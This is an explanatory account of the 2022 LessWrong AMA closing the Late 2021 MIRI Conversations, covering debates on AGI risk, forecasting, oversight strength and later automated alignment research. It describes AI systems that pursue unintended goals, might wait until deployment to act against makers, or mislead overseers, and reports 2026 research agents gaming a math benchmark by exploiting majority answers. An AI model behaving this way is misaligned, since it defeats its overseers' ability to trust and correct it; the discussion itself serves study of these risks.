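# The February 2022 AMA on the Late 2021 MIRI Conversations

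## The conversations and the question thread that closed them

In the autumn of 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, hosted long chatroom debates between researchers who disagreed about how great those dangers were. It published the logs in instalments as the Late 2021 MIRI Conversations. The last instalment came out on 28 February 2022, and the same day a closing thread opened on LessWrong, a web forum with a long history of argument about AI risk. The thread, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022), was an AMA ("ask me anything"). Readers posted questions, and five of the debaters had said they would like to answer them.

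The debates concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. One reader in the thread supposed that a typical AGI would have a mundane goal, such as making a profit from a steel factory. The reader argued that wiping out humanity would be a costly and risky way to reach that goal, and would leave nobody to buy the steel. Another commenter replied that nobody knew how to give a system that goal. Training searches more or less blindly for whatever internal goals lead to high scores, so the system may end up pursuing something its operators never intended. A developer who could reliably make a system pursue the factory's profit would have solved most of the alignment problem.

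Oversight means people, perhaps with AI help, inspecting and correcting an AI system's behaviour. P(doom) is the forum's shorthand for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Rohin Shah, one of the five, wrote that nobody knows how strong oversight has to be before a trained system does what its overseers wanted, and that his P(doom) depends mainly on whether the people training powerful systems will have oversight that strong. He put his P(doom) at 20 percent if AGI came as early as 2030. He was arguing against the view, in his paraphrase, that doom is "near-inevitable".

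### The debaters and their subjects

In *2021 MIRI Conversations*, Rob Bensinger says that he edited and posted the series and that Matthew Graves helped with much of the formatting. The editing was light because MIRI wanted to show how alignment researchers actually argue with one another, and it describes the transcripts as "deliberately highly unedited and raw". The transcripts are hard to read. One reader, citing LessWrong's count of 198,846 words, compared the series to a decent-sized novel and asked whether anybody planned to summarize it. The person who had written the one-paragraph outlines on MIRI's website had no such plan, and preferred that readers write partial responses from their own point of view. Ben Pace, of the LessWrong team, toyed with the idea of a small book that would cut down the long haggling over bets.

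The series has thirteen parts. Twelve are chat logs, dated from 5 September to 27 November 2021, and the other is a fictional dialogue about forecasting that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote alone. Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and the most pessimistic of the group, is central to nearly all of them. The Effective Altruism Forum's page for the series, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, lists the other main participants and their employers, which included most of the organisations then working on AI alignment.

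Richard Ngo, who had recently moved to OpenAI, argued with Yudkowsky about whether anyone could align an AI strong enough to carry out a "pivotal act", a single drastic action that ends the danger from later AGI projects. Yudkowsky thought that any system capable of such an act would have to search for plans in a way that is dangerous by default, and Ngo doubted that this idea predicted much about real systems. They began with this question and returned to it in October, after others had joined.

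Paul Christiano ran the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small research nonprofit. He disagreed with Yudkowsky about takeoff, the transition from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Christiano expected steady and fairly predictable progress, while Yudkowsky expected a surprise. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, took part in two of their sessions on takeoff. Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had a session with Yudkowsky on how far one can extrapolate from past trends.

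Shah, who worked at DeepMind, came last. He and Yudkowsky discussed why a system's abilities might carry over to new situations more readily than its good behaviour does. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, joined several conversations, mostly to restate one side's position for the other. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, discussed with Yudkowsky how an AI might turn on its makers.

### How the thread went

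The opening post listed Yudkowsky, Ngo, Christiano, Soares and Shah as the people to ask, and Wednesday 2 March as the day they were most likely to answer. All five spoke for themselves, not their employers. MIRI said in its 1 March newsletter that other participants might also answer. Cotra and Shulman were the obvious candidates, but neither appears to have commented. They are mentioned only in a note thanking everyone who had taken part.

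People without a LessWrong account could leave questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, for someone to copy across. One such question asked whether AGI was a greater threat to human existence than, say, an engineered pandemic. "For sure", Soares replied. He thought nuclear war, climate change and natural pandemics were global catastrophes at most, because it is difficult to kill everybody without trying to. He allowed that designing a virus to do so might be easier than building AGI. But nobody was putting vast resources into such a virus, whereas companies were spending billions of dollars a year on AGI, and he expected that if they succeeded, the resulting system would work towards human extinction as a by-product of some other goal.

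The thread grew to about 200 comments, many of them by readers talking to one another. Of the five, Shah wrote by far the most, and he was the only one to reply to several of the questions. Christiano gave a handful of long, careful answers. Soares gave a few answers and also asked the optimists a question. Yudkowsky's replies ran from two sentences to a few short paragraphs, and he left some questions addressed to him unanswered. Pace asked him and Soares whose work, apart from their own, had changed their minds about alignment, and asked Yudkowsky what he would expect to see in a world that was well prepared to exploit a lucky break. Nobody replied to either question. Ngo wrote only two short comments, although a good part of the thread was about things he had said in the debates.

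A more playful question from Pace shows the difference in manner. He asked the participants to imagine a standard university textbook of the future that explains how to build an AGI. He wanted to know where in the book they would find machine learning and where they would find logical induction, a MIRI theory of how to reason about unproven mathematical statements. He also asked how long they would take to write the book if they could not die, and whether they could name any of the chapters.

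- Ngo gave machine learning a key role and logical induction a sidebar. He offered four chapter titles ("Planning, Abstraction, Reasoning, Self-awareness") and skipped the question about time.
- Christiano first objected that there would be no AGI textbook, any more than there is a textbook of industrialization. He then guessed that, alone with one of 2022's computing clusters, he would need between ten thousand and a hundred million years to build an AI that made his own contributions obsolete. Writing the book would be little work after that. About half of its contents would be smarter versions of things already known.
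- Shah worked his number out aloud. If AGI was 10 to 100 years away, and something like a million people would be working on it near the end, the world was going to spend around ten million person-years on the job. He adjusted for his own ability, for the value of unbroken thinking time and for several other things, and arrived at a median of about a hundred thousand years, with wide uncertainty. Logical induction did not appear in his book.

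These numbers are too rough to rely on, and Shah introduced his with "Jeez, who knows". But they explain why readers can learn much more about Shah's thinking than about Ngo's from the thread.

Matthew Barnett, another reader, listed eight things that an alignment researcher might learn, for instance that AGI would arrive in half the expected time or that misalignment would do half the expected damage. He asked alignment researchers how much each would change their work, and only Shah answered. Shah went through all eight and said that most would change little. Halving the damage would change nothing, since "averting 50% of an existential catastrophe is still really good". Shorter timelines would make influence over the organisations building AGI more important, but he was already well placed for that at DeepMind, so his work would not change much. With twice as much time, he might turn to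 more speculative theory, perhaps at ARC.

Shah was still answering questions a month later. A latecomer asked how likely it was that an AI catastrophe, if one happened, would come only after deployment and not during training. Shah thought about 95 percent, though he had not thought hard about it. His reasons were that developers probably watch a system less closely once it is in use, and that it runs for far longer then. He estimated that more than 99 percent of the inputs a system ever receives arrive after deployment, so an AI waiting for an opportunity would most likely find it then.

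### Who could help

Many readers wanted to know what they themselves should do. A student who had just finished a mathematics degree and was starting a doctorate in computer science expected to need a few more years to gain the technical skills, and asked Yudkowsky for advice on entering the field so late, as Yudkowsky saw it. Yudkowsky answered that he had none to give for now: "It's not clear to me what makes a difference at this point." Another reader asked whether he could at least give the advice that would work in the ten percent of worlds that were not doomed, but he did not take up the question.

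The reply was bleak but consistent with Yudkowsky's earlier statements. In a discussion from early September 2021, which MIRI lists as context for the series, he had called the situation "incredibly grim". He thought the field had made almost no progress on alignment, and he had no research ideas that seemed likely to change that. He did recommend a few things that might help if the situation turned out to be better than he believed, including finding exceptional researchers with new ideas. That is advice for someone running an organisation, and it is of little use to a student who doubts they have the skills.

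Christiano and Shah were more encouraging when they answered a reader called Matt Putz. He asked what fraction of people could do useful alignment work if they had a grounding in the subject, good mentors and full-time funding. He meant direct work, which included engineering at an AI safety company but not running errands for a gifted researcher. He saw that an honest answer might be unwelcome, because it could imply that most people already in the field were not being useful.

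Christiano spoke only about theoretical work like his own and said he was guessing. In the long run he expected alignment to resemble other sciences, in which a few people make outsized contributions but a healthy field has room for a great many. He said the difficulty in 2022 was growing quickly without a "good idea what's going on" and without a ready test case, since the systems people worried about did not exist yet. For the near future he put the bar at about the level of someone who "would get a tenure-track role at a top university". He saw more room for people willing to work on their own, but thought this was harder and called for initiative more than the qualities a hiring process picks up.

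Shah first took the question literally and answered about 100 percent, since almost anyone could *possibly* produce something useful. He then asked instead whom the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in this area, should be willing to pay. His answer was most people who could get into a machine learning PhD programme at any university, and about as many again who could not, such as strong programmers with no talent for the other things academia requires. They would need motivation and a good mentor.

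Part of the gap between the two bars comes from mentorship. Shah said that mentors were scarce and spent their time with the strongest candidates, and he did not think the weaker ones were worth funding without a mentor for the time being. In practice, his threshold was therefore much higher than "any university" suggests. Christiano also thought that the near-term question was how to use scarce mentorship. Shah and Yudkowsky's disagreement about the existing research is harder to resolve. Shah believed that the existing mentors had ideas that ordinary, competent research could advance, and he hoped that within a few years people would be able to learn these ideas from written material and work on them alone. If Yudkowsky was right that the field had almost nothing worth advancing, more competent researchers would not help much. The student's prospects depended on which of them had judged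 the existing research correctly, and that was one of the questions the debates had failed to settle.

MIRI had somewhat more to offer applicants than Yudkowsky's reply suggests. When asked about jobs for programmers, Bensinger wrote that the institute was hiring only a little and was short of two kinds of people: executives who understood its aims and could run a large project mostly unaided, and people who could come up with promising new ideas about alignment. He wrote that the second kind mattered far more and was rarer. He told them to post their ideas on LessWrong, and said it would be "crazy" not to fund anyone whose ideas offered even a little hope. He directed engineers to Redwood Research, another alignment group, which needed them more.

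One participant proposed hiring Terence Tao, often called the greatest living mathematician. The reply was that MIRI would certainly pay him if he wanted to work on the problem, but that every adviser consulted about such schemes had said money does not get people of that calibre to work on problems that don't interest them. The reply added that MIRI had already found this to be true of university professors. One reader thought the advice was worth testing on Tao himself. Another pointed out that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had said he had already talked to Tao about the problem.

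## What the debates achieved, and the dispute over how to forecast

A reader called Signer asked what the debates had been for. As far as Signer could tell, nearly all the participants already put the chance of catastrophe above 5 percent, which was reason enough to work on global coordination. Shah replied in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* that he had not been trying to change anyone's P(doom). The number matters to people who compare causes, such as Open Philanthropy's staff, he said, but it mattered little to him. He said that people who disagree widely about it usually have very different models of the problem, and he wanted to acquire models he could use later.

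Shah estimated that coming to believe a new model would be worth more than everything else he did in a year, because it would guide his research for years. Believing Yudkowsky's model would change that research completely, since Shah took it to imply that his work was useless. He had not expected to adopt the model and did not do so, but he was confident that he could now state Yudkowsky's view much better than before. He could not name a belief that had changed, though he said he was bad at noticing such changes.

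Another commenter agreed with Shah that the models mattered more than the number. The commenter wrote that caring about AI risk at all is an indispensable but small step, because people who care still disagree about how hard alignment is and which research could help. Signer answered that an indispensable step ought to come first, and that spreading even the less pessimistic models might do more good than reconciling the competing models. That is a reasonable plan for persuading outsiders, but the debaters already worked on the problem, and changing their models could lead them to change jobs.

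Vaniver, a LessWrong regular, quoted Ngo's verdict on his debates with Yudkowsky at the start of the longest exchange in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*. Ngo found Yudkowsky's core intuitions about intelligence fairly plausible, but not compelling enough to support all the conclusions Yudkowsky drew from them. He thought their discussions kept returning to their different attitudes towards high-level abstractions, and that more debate would do the same. He thought it would be more productive to inhabit Yudkowsky's worldview deeply enough to "rederive his conclusions" and explain them afresh, which might then lead to clearer cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change someone's mind.

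Christiano was less drawn to the worldview. He was somewhat sceptical of Yudkowsky's way of thinking about the future, and he joined the discussion because he felt Yudkowsky was "overselling" it. But he thought the trouble probably came more from differences in how they communicate than in how they think.

### One story or many

Vaniver wanted to know why Yudkowsky seemed to speak from a single coherent picture of the world, his "mainline", while the others often said things that were merely not absurd. In one exchange, it seemed to Vaniver that Ngo was offering optimism to balance Yudkowsky's pessimism, without trying to say what he himself expected. Vaniver suggested that the others might have equally complete pictures but be worse at showing them, or that they might think differently. Another possibility was that the coherence was an illusion, and that Yudkowsky used narrow models like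 everyone else but was more confident that they applied broadly.

Ngo pointed out that other people will look like this to someone who knows more than they do, and also to someone who is overconfident, so Vaniver could not tell from his impression which of the two Yudkowsky was. Ngo also thought the positions were reversed when Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to forecast the next decade of machine learning. Vaniver granted that Christiano had been willing to be specific there and Yudkowsky had not. But he thought that admitting to having no special knowledge, as Yudkowsky had, was different from being unable to describe how things might go right.

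Ngo had also objected earlier that a political history written in Yudkowsky's style would leave out sentences such as "and then we survived the cold war". Vaniver guessed that a Yudkowsky of the 1930s would have given nuclear weapons a 3 to 30 percent chance of turning out all right, and that the Yudkowsky of the 2020s gave AGI 0.03 to 3 percent. Vaniver conceded that a reader could not have worked out these figures from the debates. Ngo's objection is sound, because anyone who trusts a gloomy way of forecasting should also test it on the dangers that people survived.

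Christiano said he did have a complete picture, in the form of a broad distribution over possible worlds. He thought it gave probabilistic answers to many more questions than Yudkowsky's did. Vaniver described keeping two to five fully worked-out hypotheses in mind and shifting weight among them as evidence arrived. Christiano's own habit was closer to drawing random samples. He imagined a number of possible worlds, and if he noticed an inconsistency in them, he threw them away and drew new ones that took it into account. Nobody can imagine a world in full, so he mostly relied on intuitions about what fits together and occasionally checked them by filling in the details.

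This gave him a theory of why the debates had stalled. Yudkowsky believes that strong regularities hold across all plausible worlds. When someone describes a hopeful world, Yudkowsky looks for a feature that breaks one of these regularities, and that feature then seems to him obviously improbable. The other person sees a scenario that is unlikely only in the way every detailed scenario is. Asking each of them to describe their mainline does not help, because each would have to pick one world from many improbable ones. Christiano called this a guess, but it explains why two people could discuss the same story at length without finding where they differed.

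Shah was puzzled that anyone would regard a mainline as an ideal. He understood the word to mean a confident view of the future in which the answers to many questions are consistent with each other and each has a probability above 50 percent. An ideal reasoner keeps a list of hypotheses and adjusts their weights as evidence comes in. Speaking from a mainline sounded to him like keeping one hypothesis and dropping the rest. He was happy to have a mainline about whether rain makes the pavement wet, but not about something as uncertain as the future of AI. Some of what he had said in the debates, such as his thought experiment about unlimited oversight, was never meant as a forecast.

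Part of the dispute was over the meaning of "mainline". Vaniver used a weaker definition, in which the mainline is whichever hypothesis has the most weight, even if that is well below half. Shah said that by this definition he had sometimes spoken from his mainline, and that whenever he talked about whole worlds, he had talked about one of his top ten. Vaniver also compared a mainline to a start-up's business plan. The founders know that events won't follow the plan exactly, but they still need one in which the whole thing works. Another commenter also liked mainlines, but noted that a person who sees ten very different futures, each with a probability of about 10 percent, can choose a mainline only by deciding rather arbitrarily which similarities between them count.

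Soares thought Shah had mistaken the complaint for a claim that people can't hold several scenarios in mind. The complaint was that people usually handle a large set of possibilities by listing properties, as one might sort numbers into even and odd, and then lose track of which properties exclude each other. Someone who claims to be imagining a number that is both even and odd does not prove it by pointing out that 14 is even and 7 is odd. People can avoid this mistake by producing one concrete case that has all the properties at once. Soares said almost nobody visibly tried to do this for hopeful AGI scenarios, and he urged Shah to describe one to Yudkowsky in great detail.

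John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, explained the technique more generally. Someone building a mathematical model writes down the conditions a system should satisfy, then looks for one example that satisfies them all before proving anything from them. Such an example shows that the conditions do not contradict each other and helps to show what they leave open. A forecaster can do the same with things that only tend to happen, and the example need not be likely. Oliver Habryka of the LessWrong team added a passage in which the physicist Richard Feynman describes doing this while listening to mathematicians. As they stated the conditions of a theorem, he pictured balls that changed colour and grew hair to match, and he called the theorem false if it did not hold for them.

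Shah agreed that the technique was very useful, although he would not have called it mainline prediction. It is less useful in forecasting than in mathematics, because one consistent example proves that several hoped-for properties can occur together, and so have a nonzero joint probability, but not that they often do. Wentworth wrote that after finding an example, one knows that a high probability for some of the properties does not imply a low probability for the others. That claim is too strong, because two compatible properties can still occur together very rarely.

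### Soares's request for a hopeful story

In a separate question, Soares asked Ngo, Christiano and Shah for a story in which things go well. The story could be full of implausibly concrete details, as long as it belonged to some fairly large group of outcomes that they found plausible. This avoided Christiano's difficulty, because Soares was asking for a sample, not a forecast. He was especially interested in what people would use early AGI systems for, or how else they would prevent a catastrophic deployment.

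Only Shah answered. He linked to a document he had written, he thought in one sitting, a couple of years earlier at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group in Berkeley. He still endorsed the gist of what it said about organisations and the systems they would deploy. But it dealt mostly with the period before any system could kill everyone, and he said it did not fully answer the question.

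A reader pointed out that interpretability tools, which let researchers see what a network is computing, might reveal that an AI was planning to kill its makers without giving them any way to fix it. The document's story would then need a last-minute miracle. Shah agreed that the document did not address this. He had not brought the document up in the debates because he thought the real disagreement was about the mechanisms underlying intelligence, which it barely discussed.

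Soares did not get the story he wanted, but silence in a comment thread is weak evidence that nobody could write one. Shah maintained that he had given a fairly concrete answer each time he was asked for one during the debates. The longest described a training method in which AI systems argue with each other in ordinary language. Shah said that Yudkowsky had wanted so much detail that Shah ended up describing a "stupidly inefficient version", not the one he would expect people to use. Shah had also been trying to prove that the technical properties could exist together, and had left out the social ones, while Soares wanted to see both in the same world.

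### When multiplying probabilities misleads

Yudkowsky had generalized the complaint in his debate with Shah. He said that any consistent story about underlying mechanisms will give "less optimistic forecasts" than "freely combining surface desiderata", which means listing desirable properties and assuming they can all be had together. Vaniver agreed, with the quibble that the consistent story might be exactly as optimistic, because requiring consistency can remove possible solutions but never add any. He had once made the mistake himself. Arrow's impossibility theorem proves that no ranked voting system can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, and he did not believe it until he had to write out a complete voting rule that met them and couldn't.

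Shah accepted the abstract point but thought it had little to do with the dispute. He argued that someone who freely combined all the most optimistic properties would put the chance of doom at about zero. His own estimate was well above that, so the claim that the true figure is at least zero gave him no reason to think doom nearly inevitable. Vaniver replied that failing to check a single property could lead someone to put the chance of doom at 5 percent when it was really 100 percent.

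Shah suspected that he and Vaniver had different calculations in mind. In the one he attributed to Vaniver, a researcher describes possible AI designs by features such as "goal-directed" or "capable of destroying the world" and looks for a good combination without checking whether the features are compatible. Shah agreed that this researcher will sometimes find a solution where none exists and will never make the opposite mistake. Shah said that he instead starts from uncertain facts about the world, such as whether a pile of simple heuristics can add up to human-level intelligence, and gives each a probability. To judge a proposed solution, he asks which of these facts it depends on and multiplies their probabilities as if they were independent.

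Suppose one fact has probability p and another has probability q. Shah's estimate that both hold is p × q. The true value can lie anywhere in this range:

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(p, q)

The upper limit holds because both things cannot happen more often than the rarer of them does. The lower limit holds because p + q − P(A and B) is the probability that at least one of them happens, and this cannot exceed 1. The product p × q always lies within the range, so the truth may be on either side of it. Shah and Vaniver used whole numbers to illustrate this:

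| Properties of a random whole number | p | q | Estimate (p × q) | True value | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, and odd | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Even, and divisible by 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0 to 0.25 |
| Odd, and divisible by 3 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0 to 0.333 |

Multiplying the two probabilities gives too high an answer when the properties tend to exclude each other, and too low an answer when they tend to occur together. Vaniver still thought this method leaned towards optimism, because the joint probability can fall below the smaller of the two but cannot rise above the larger. It cannot rise above the smaller one either, but his conclusion does not follow. The product also never exceeds the smaller probability, so it may be too low.

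A long list of requirements leaves much more room to be too pessimistic than too optimistic. If a plan depends on ten things, each with a probability of 0.5, multiplying gives about 0.001. The true probability could be as low as zero, about 0.001 below the estimate, or as high as 0.5, about 500 times the estimate, if the ten always occur together.

Searching introduces optimism because each additional try raises the estimated chance of success. Vaniver noted that if a quarter of all numbers were both even and odd, one would expect to find such a number after checking a few. If each of n independent tries succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.25, this is 0.68 after four numbers and approaches 1 as more are checked, even though no number is both even and odd.

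The same thing can happen with research plans. Suppose a researcher thinks of ten alignment schemes and gives each a 10 percent chance of working. The formula gives a chance of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, that at least one works. But if all ten depend on the same fact about the world, and that fact has a 10 percent chance of being true, they will succeed or fail together, and the chance that any works is at most 10 percent. Shah agreed that this would be a systematic error and said he did not reason that way.

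A subtler version is harder to avoid. Someone who picks the most promising of many proposals will tend to pick one they have overrated, perhaps because they haven't noticed that two of its features conflict. This can happen even if they underrate proposals in general as often as they overrate them. This selection effect is the best argument for Yudkowsky's claim, and it applies to a whole field of researchers as much as to one person.

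Bensinger gave an example of how detail can remove this kind of optimism. Signer had asked how it could ever be right to become more pessimistic now on the grounds that every future detail would make one more pessimistic anyway. Bensinger imagined someone who assumes that one of their siblings will take out the rubbish today, then remembers that Alice is staying with a friend, Bob never does it and Carol is busy with a class project. If every possibility leads to the same conclusion, one can draw it without knowing which possibility is real. Signer replied that the hard part was narrowing down the possibilities. That is true for AI, where nobody has a complete list of them.

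### Cultured meat and Dota

Vaniver's real-world example was cultured meat, which companies grow from animal cells in tanks called bioreactors. He cited a recent analysis that he read as showing a contradiction in the industry's plans. A bigger bioreactor does better on some criteria and a smaller one on others. Forecasters expected great progress on all the criteria because progress was possible on each, but that would require bioreactors to be both much bigger and much smaller. Design can sometimes resolve such a conflict. For example, if one criterion depends on volume and another on surface area, a porous material can fit a huge surface into a tiny space. Vaniver believed that this wouldn't work for bioreactors because both criteria depended on volume.

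Shah conceded that if the description was correct, his method would make the same mistake. The example therefore shows that treating features separately can make people too optimistic about a real technology, but not how often this happens, since Vaniver chose a case in which someone had already found the contradiction.

Shah answered with OpenAI Five, the AI system that beat professional players at the team video game Dota 2, as an example of many abilities coming together far more easily than people had expected. Winning seemed to require planning at several levels, guessing what the system could not see, cooperating with teammates and understanding cause and effect, among other abilities, and people thought it very unlikely that one algorithm would have them all. As Shah understood it, even OpenAI, the most optimistic of everyone, had expected to need a special method for planning at several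 levels. A standard trial-and-error training algorithm turned out to be enough, with extra rewards for partial progress and some random variation in the game's conditions.

This is a good counterexample to the idea that treating features separately always makes people optimistic. It does not refute Yudkowsky's point, which was about people who assume that every desirable property can be had at once. Such people would have expected OpenAI Five to succeed. The example also concerns only abilities, while Yudkowsky's pessimism depends on whether one system can be both very capable and safe, and success at Dota is no evidence that it can.

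Neither example could settle whether the optimists were biased. Vaniver said that Yudkowsky thinks nearly everybody leans towards optimism by default. Shah knew that Yudkowsky believed this of him and disagreed. Raemon, another commenter, said he had been in Shah's position: someone kept telling him that a particular bias lay behind his arguments, while he could see that his arguments were good. Eventually he decided that both were true. On the day he realised this, he put his thinking at about 65 percent good argument and 15 percent bias, and on other days it might have been the other way round. He did not claim to know what Shah was thinking, but if he was right about his own thinking, Shah could not rule out bias by introspection alone.

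Vaniver also worried that people were leaving it to Yudkowsky to find the flaws in their proposals. Shah objected strongly, saying that he tried to break his own proposals, disagreed with Yudkowsky about what was wrong with them, and usually did not ask him because he did not expect the answer to be useful. Vaniver apologised for his wording and named a recent project at Christiano's ARC as a great example of researchers attacking their own ideas.

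When Vaniver asked how Shah's method could avoid missing contradictions, Shah said that it couldn't, and that he did not see how anyone's method could. With more time, he would add important factors he had left out and consider pairs of factors together. He would also redefine some factors so that they depended less on each other, for instance by asking what the world will be like a certain number of years before the critical period rather than in a certain calendar year. Finally, he would take one partly described world, fill in many more details and look for contradictions, which is very nearly the exercise Soares had recommended. Shah and Yudkowsky still disagreed about what to believe before anyone had done this exercise. Yudkowsky expected the details to make the picture worse, while Shah saw no reason to expect a change in either direction.

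## Why alignment looked hard to some and tractable to others

Yudkowsky had specific reasons for expecting the details to look bad, and readers of *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* asked about several of them. One reader did not see why an AI that helped with alignment had to be dangerous. Inner alignment seemed to this reader like a mathematical problem, which a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, might solve without knowing anything about people or the world. Inner alignment means making sure that a trained system pursues the objective its developers trained it on. Choosing an objective worth pursuing is a separate task, called outer alignment.

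### The theorem nobody could state

Yudkowsky replied that if anyone could state a theorem whose proof would save the world, humanity would be "a great deal closer to survival". The reader then sketched one, which would assert that there is an optimizer that never, while running, creates other optimizers that defeat its objective. A proof that constructed such an optimizer would provide both its design and the guarantee. The reader asked whether the problem was that the theorem was hard to state, that it wouldn't be useful, or that the search itself was dangerous.

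The answer, almost certainly from Yudkowsky, was that the hard part was stating the theorem, and that the danger of the search did not matter by comparison. He asked the reader to state a theorem that an AGI would put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate without destroying the world. The AGI would have to invent all the technology for this itself. He wrote that anyone who could state that theorem would have done "250% of the work required to align an AGI".

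Soares explained why with some notation. Let A be the set of possible actions and O the set of possible outcomes. A description of how actions lead to outcomes is a function A → O. An agent takes in such a description and gives back an action, so it has the type (A → O) → A. Call the description w, and let u be a function that gives each outcome a value. The ideal agent is then easy to write down:

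f(w) = the action a in A that makes u(w(a)) as large as possible

This function exists, but knowing that is not useful. A theorem about a practical version, one that finds a fairly good action with limited computing power, would still guarantee only that the agent chooses well *if* someone gives it the right w and u. Soares thought supplying those was an enormous part of the work. Physicists do not yet have an exact description of the universe, and an optimizer would need a much coarser one anyway. Someone must also work out what follows from each action and how good the result is. People who could do all this would have solved alignment and could probably build the system directly, without a theorem prover. Soares granted that a simpler theorem might enable some pivotal act, but he had never heard of a candidate.

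The reader then made a smaller claim, that a method for making a system pursue *any* chosen objective would be progress, even if it delivered the strawberries "almost certainly while destroying the world". The reader argued that in 2022 nobody could have built a machine that reliably maximised paperclips, even on purpose. Nobody replied. The point is fair, because Soares had shown only that such a theorem would not be enough. But the reader admitted to not really understanding what "optimization" is, so the smaller theorem also lacked a precise statement.

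AI has since become very good at finding proofs. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. He released it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). But the Riemann hypothesis has had a precise statement since 1859. A proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes a given formula, so somebody still has to make sure that the formula captures what people mean by an aligned AGI. Yudkowsky's objection therefore stands, although a researcher who did find a useful statement could now reasonably hope for a proof.

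Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, met a similar objection when he proposed a corrigible AI, one that lets people correct it or switch it off. An AI that cares only about who is in control at the end might seize power and hand it back later, so Byrnes wanted his to also care that humans *remain* in control along the way. A commenter objected that the hard part was getting a powerful system to pursue any abstract idea, and that someone who could do so might as well choose a better idea. Byrnes answered that nobody knows exactly which long-term future to ask for, so a corrigible AI would be useful in the meantime.

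### AI that does alignment research

In *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, the reader who asked about theorem provers began by quoting a passage from the debates. In it, Yudkowsky said that AI systems that do better alignment research are dangerous because of the "lethally powerful work they are doing", whatever method they use. He compared wanting a safely weak system for a "world-savingly strong" task to wanting "nonwet water".

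In 2026 researchers began to get useful alignment work out of AI agents. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude agents a small version of a central problem in the field: how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for an AI cleverer than they are. The researchers measured how much of the gap between the two a method recovers:

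recovered share = (student's score − weak supervisor's score) ÷ (score after training on correct answers − weak supervisor's score)

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. But when the team tried one of the agents' best ideas on a production model, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. The agents also cheated on a set of math problems, using the fact that the most common answer was often right to score well without solving the supervision problem.

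Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents work on ten known faults, including deception and flattery, mostly in small models. Human researchers submitted ideas for seven of the ten, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. This comparison favours the agents, because the 28 humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

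Another trial by Chen and colleagues comes closer to the situation Yudkowsky had in mind. They had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of a somewhat stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on an alignment audit. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent.

These experiments refute the idea that an AI must be lethal before it can do any useful alignment research. But Yudkowsky was talking about research strong enough to save the world, and none of the agents did anything like that. The results leave open whether many modest improvements can add up to research that strong, with each generation of AI helping to align the next.

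In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) give a reason for doubt that applies even if the AI is neither lethal nor disloyal. They call a task crisp if experts can reliably agree on whether an answer is right, as with a proof, and fuzzy if they cannot. Deciding whether the next AI is safe is a fuzzy task. Researchers cannot safely test it where it could do serious harm, so they rely on indirect tests, whose errors may have a common cause. Suppose three tests each have a 10 percent chance of missing a dangerous system. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it 0.1 percent of the time. If they all miss the same systems, the figure is 10 percent. Bowkis and colleagues add that training an AI to win human reviewers' approval will concentrate its mistakes where reviewers are least likely to notice them.

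The evidence so far fits this division. As with the theorem prover, machines have advanced fastest where someone has already defined exactly what counts as success. Chen and colleagues fixed the benchmarks in advance and found that starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied benchmark creation, where the task is to decide what to measure, and found that people still played a pivotal role, above all in coming up with ideas.

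### How much oversight is enough

Shah hoped oversight would make AI safe. In the debates he had imagined people with unlimited capacity for oversight, who could understand everything about an AI and re-engineer it to be safe. Vaniver was unconvinced. He wrote that he might see every detail of an AGI's thinking and still not know whether it was aligned with him, because he did not fully understand what he wanted. He also objected that someone might steal the code before the overseers had fixed it.

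Shah replied that working out what one wants is the user's problem, and that theft was outside his technical question. He conceded that overseers who understood a program completely might still fail to predict its long-term behavior, though he thought they would probably be fine.

Vaniver's better objection was that people may not check for the right problems. He imagined operators who ask whether an AI will cure cancer, see that it will, and press the button without asking whether it will also stop them from building other AIs later. Programmers likewise fix the bugs that visibly break a program and miss those that nobody thought to test for. Shah asked why the overseers would not notice that an AI was arranging information to mislead them. Vaniver answered that the AI need not arrange anything, because overseers whose checklist is too short would miss the problem anyway.

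Vaniver also compared the argument to saying that an infinitely good engine would make a perfect car. Shah answered that he could easily describe a car with a perfect engine crashing because the steering broke, but that he struggled to describe a disaster under overseers who know everything the AI knows. He normally used the thought experiment against people who think a malicious superintelligence can defeat any oversight, and he suggested dropping it here.

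Shah's P(doom) depended mainly on how strong developers' oversight would be. On this model, the chance of doom is roughly the chance that oversight is weaker than the system they are training requires. The thought experiment suggests that some finite strength would be enough, but gives no idea how much, and the required strength may rise as systems become more capable. Shah thought that the strength of oversight depended primarily on the quality of technical research, and to a lesser degree on how sensibly institutions behave. An optimist and a pessimist can both accept this model and disagree only about how strong oversight will be and how strong it needs to be.

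### If alignment fails

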